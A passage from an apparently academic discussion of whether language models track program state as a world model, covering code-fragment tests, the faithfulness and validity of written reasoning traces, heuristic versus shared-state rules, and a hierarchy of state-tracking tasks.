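Here z(t) is the internal representation at time t, a(t) is the action, and f̂ is the change the agent has learned to predict. None of the agents was faithful, and some earned high rewards despite poor internal predictions. In one type of agent, other trained parts made up for the errors. For code, a(t) would be a line of the program, so the equation would test how the state changes, which is the part of a world model that Li and colleagues' definition leaves out.

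### The test applied to code

The comparison of histories works for programs too. These three fragments each set `a` and `b`:

```python
# Fragment A
a = 1 + 2
b = a + 5

# Fragment B
b = 2 * 4
a = b - 5

# Fragment C
a = 1 + 2
b = a + 6
```

A and B look quite different but end in the same state, with `a` equal to 3 and `b` equal to 8. A and C differ in a single character but end in different states, because C sets `b` to 9. The values 3, 8 and 9 don't appear anywhere in the fragments, so the model can't copy them. A researcher would then add the same line to each fragment and ask what it prints:

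| Added line | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(a)` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `print(b > 5)` | True | True | True |
| `print(b % 2)` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `print(a * b)` | 24 | 24 | 27 |

If a model tracks state, it should give the same answers after A and B for every added line, but different answers after A and C for the last two. A model that relies on how the code looks would confuse A with C more often. A test that used only the first two added lines couldn't distinguish A from C.

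The answers don't have to be right for the test to be useful. Suppose the correct value of `a * b` is 24. If a model outputs 25 after both A and B, it may have the right state but multiply incorrectly. If it outputs 24 after A and 27 after B, something went wrong before the multiplication. An ordinary accuracy score would count 25 and 27 as the same kind of mistake. The test would need many such fragments, since two wrong answers can also agree by chance.

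All three fragments use the same prompt and reasoning effort, which removes two of the doubts about premise 1, but text encoding and arithmetic difficulty can still differ. Vafa and colleagues developed their measures for worlds with a finite number of states, whereas a program's state can include numbers of any size. The test also measures only behaviour, so Block's table would pass it.

### Evidence from written steps

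Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reasoning by its intermediate steps as well as its final answers. They set two standards. A written trace is *valid* if each step is correct and the steps fit together. It is *faithful* if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer.

A researcher can test whether a trace is faithful by changing a step. In CWM's trace of the small function that returns `a * b`, `a` is 5 and `b` is 3, so the result is 15. If the researcher changes the 5 to a 6 and lets the model continue, it should answer 18 if it uses the trace. If it still answers 15, the written value probably didn't affect its answer.

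These standards are practical because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of most leading models. But the standards apply only to the state that a model writes down. When a model answers directly, there is no trace to check, so researchers need probes and interventions instead.

Nwadike and colleagues also reject the view that reasoning requires a world model. They think this view confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. The two are harder to separate in program execution, where the computation consists of updating information about the program.

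### Local rules and partial state tracking

Many results are consistent with a model that has many narrow rules and tracks some of the state. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic seemed to rely on "bags of heuristics". A similar collection for code might include rules such as "`sorted` puts the smallest item first" and "`x - x` is 0".

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes another kind of partial tracking. It tested models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, on descriptions of objects moving between boxes. A probe of the last token's hidden state couldn't recover where all the objects were. The study concludes that the model collects what it needs about one box once the question mentions it, instead of updating the whole arrangement as it reads. A programmer who wants to know the final value of `b` may also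 skip every line that doesn't affect it.

Some researchers would say that such a system has no world model, because its knowledge is incomplete and fails in unfamiliar cases. The orbit network's results support this view, since the forces it predicted followed a different law in each sample.

A language model could use local rules and still have a world model. The language C\* consists of 78 small-step rules, and a program that runs C\* code only applies them one at a time. Yet it tracks state perfectly, because all the rules read and change the same record of the variables. A set of rules deserves to be called a world model if the rules share a state in this way, so that each rule's result becomes the next rule's input, even in new combinations. Rules that go directly from a program's surface features to its output don't qualify, however many there are.

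A world model can also leave things out. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct Othello boards, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had recovered "enough of" the board for the task it was originally trained on. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise allows representations that merge several states of the world into one. For a program that prints only whether `b` is even, a model could merge 8 with 10 and still predict the output correctly, but it would fail if `print(b)` were added.

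It therefore makes sense to specify which programs a model can track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how variables change. In the easiest class, each variable receives a value only once. In the next, a program can overwrite variables. Harder classes let variables affect one another, at first in limited ways and then without restriction. Rahmani's programs, which repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, belong to the hardest class. A model could have a reliable world model for simple assignments and still have to guess the result of a long shuffle.
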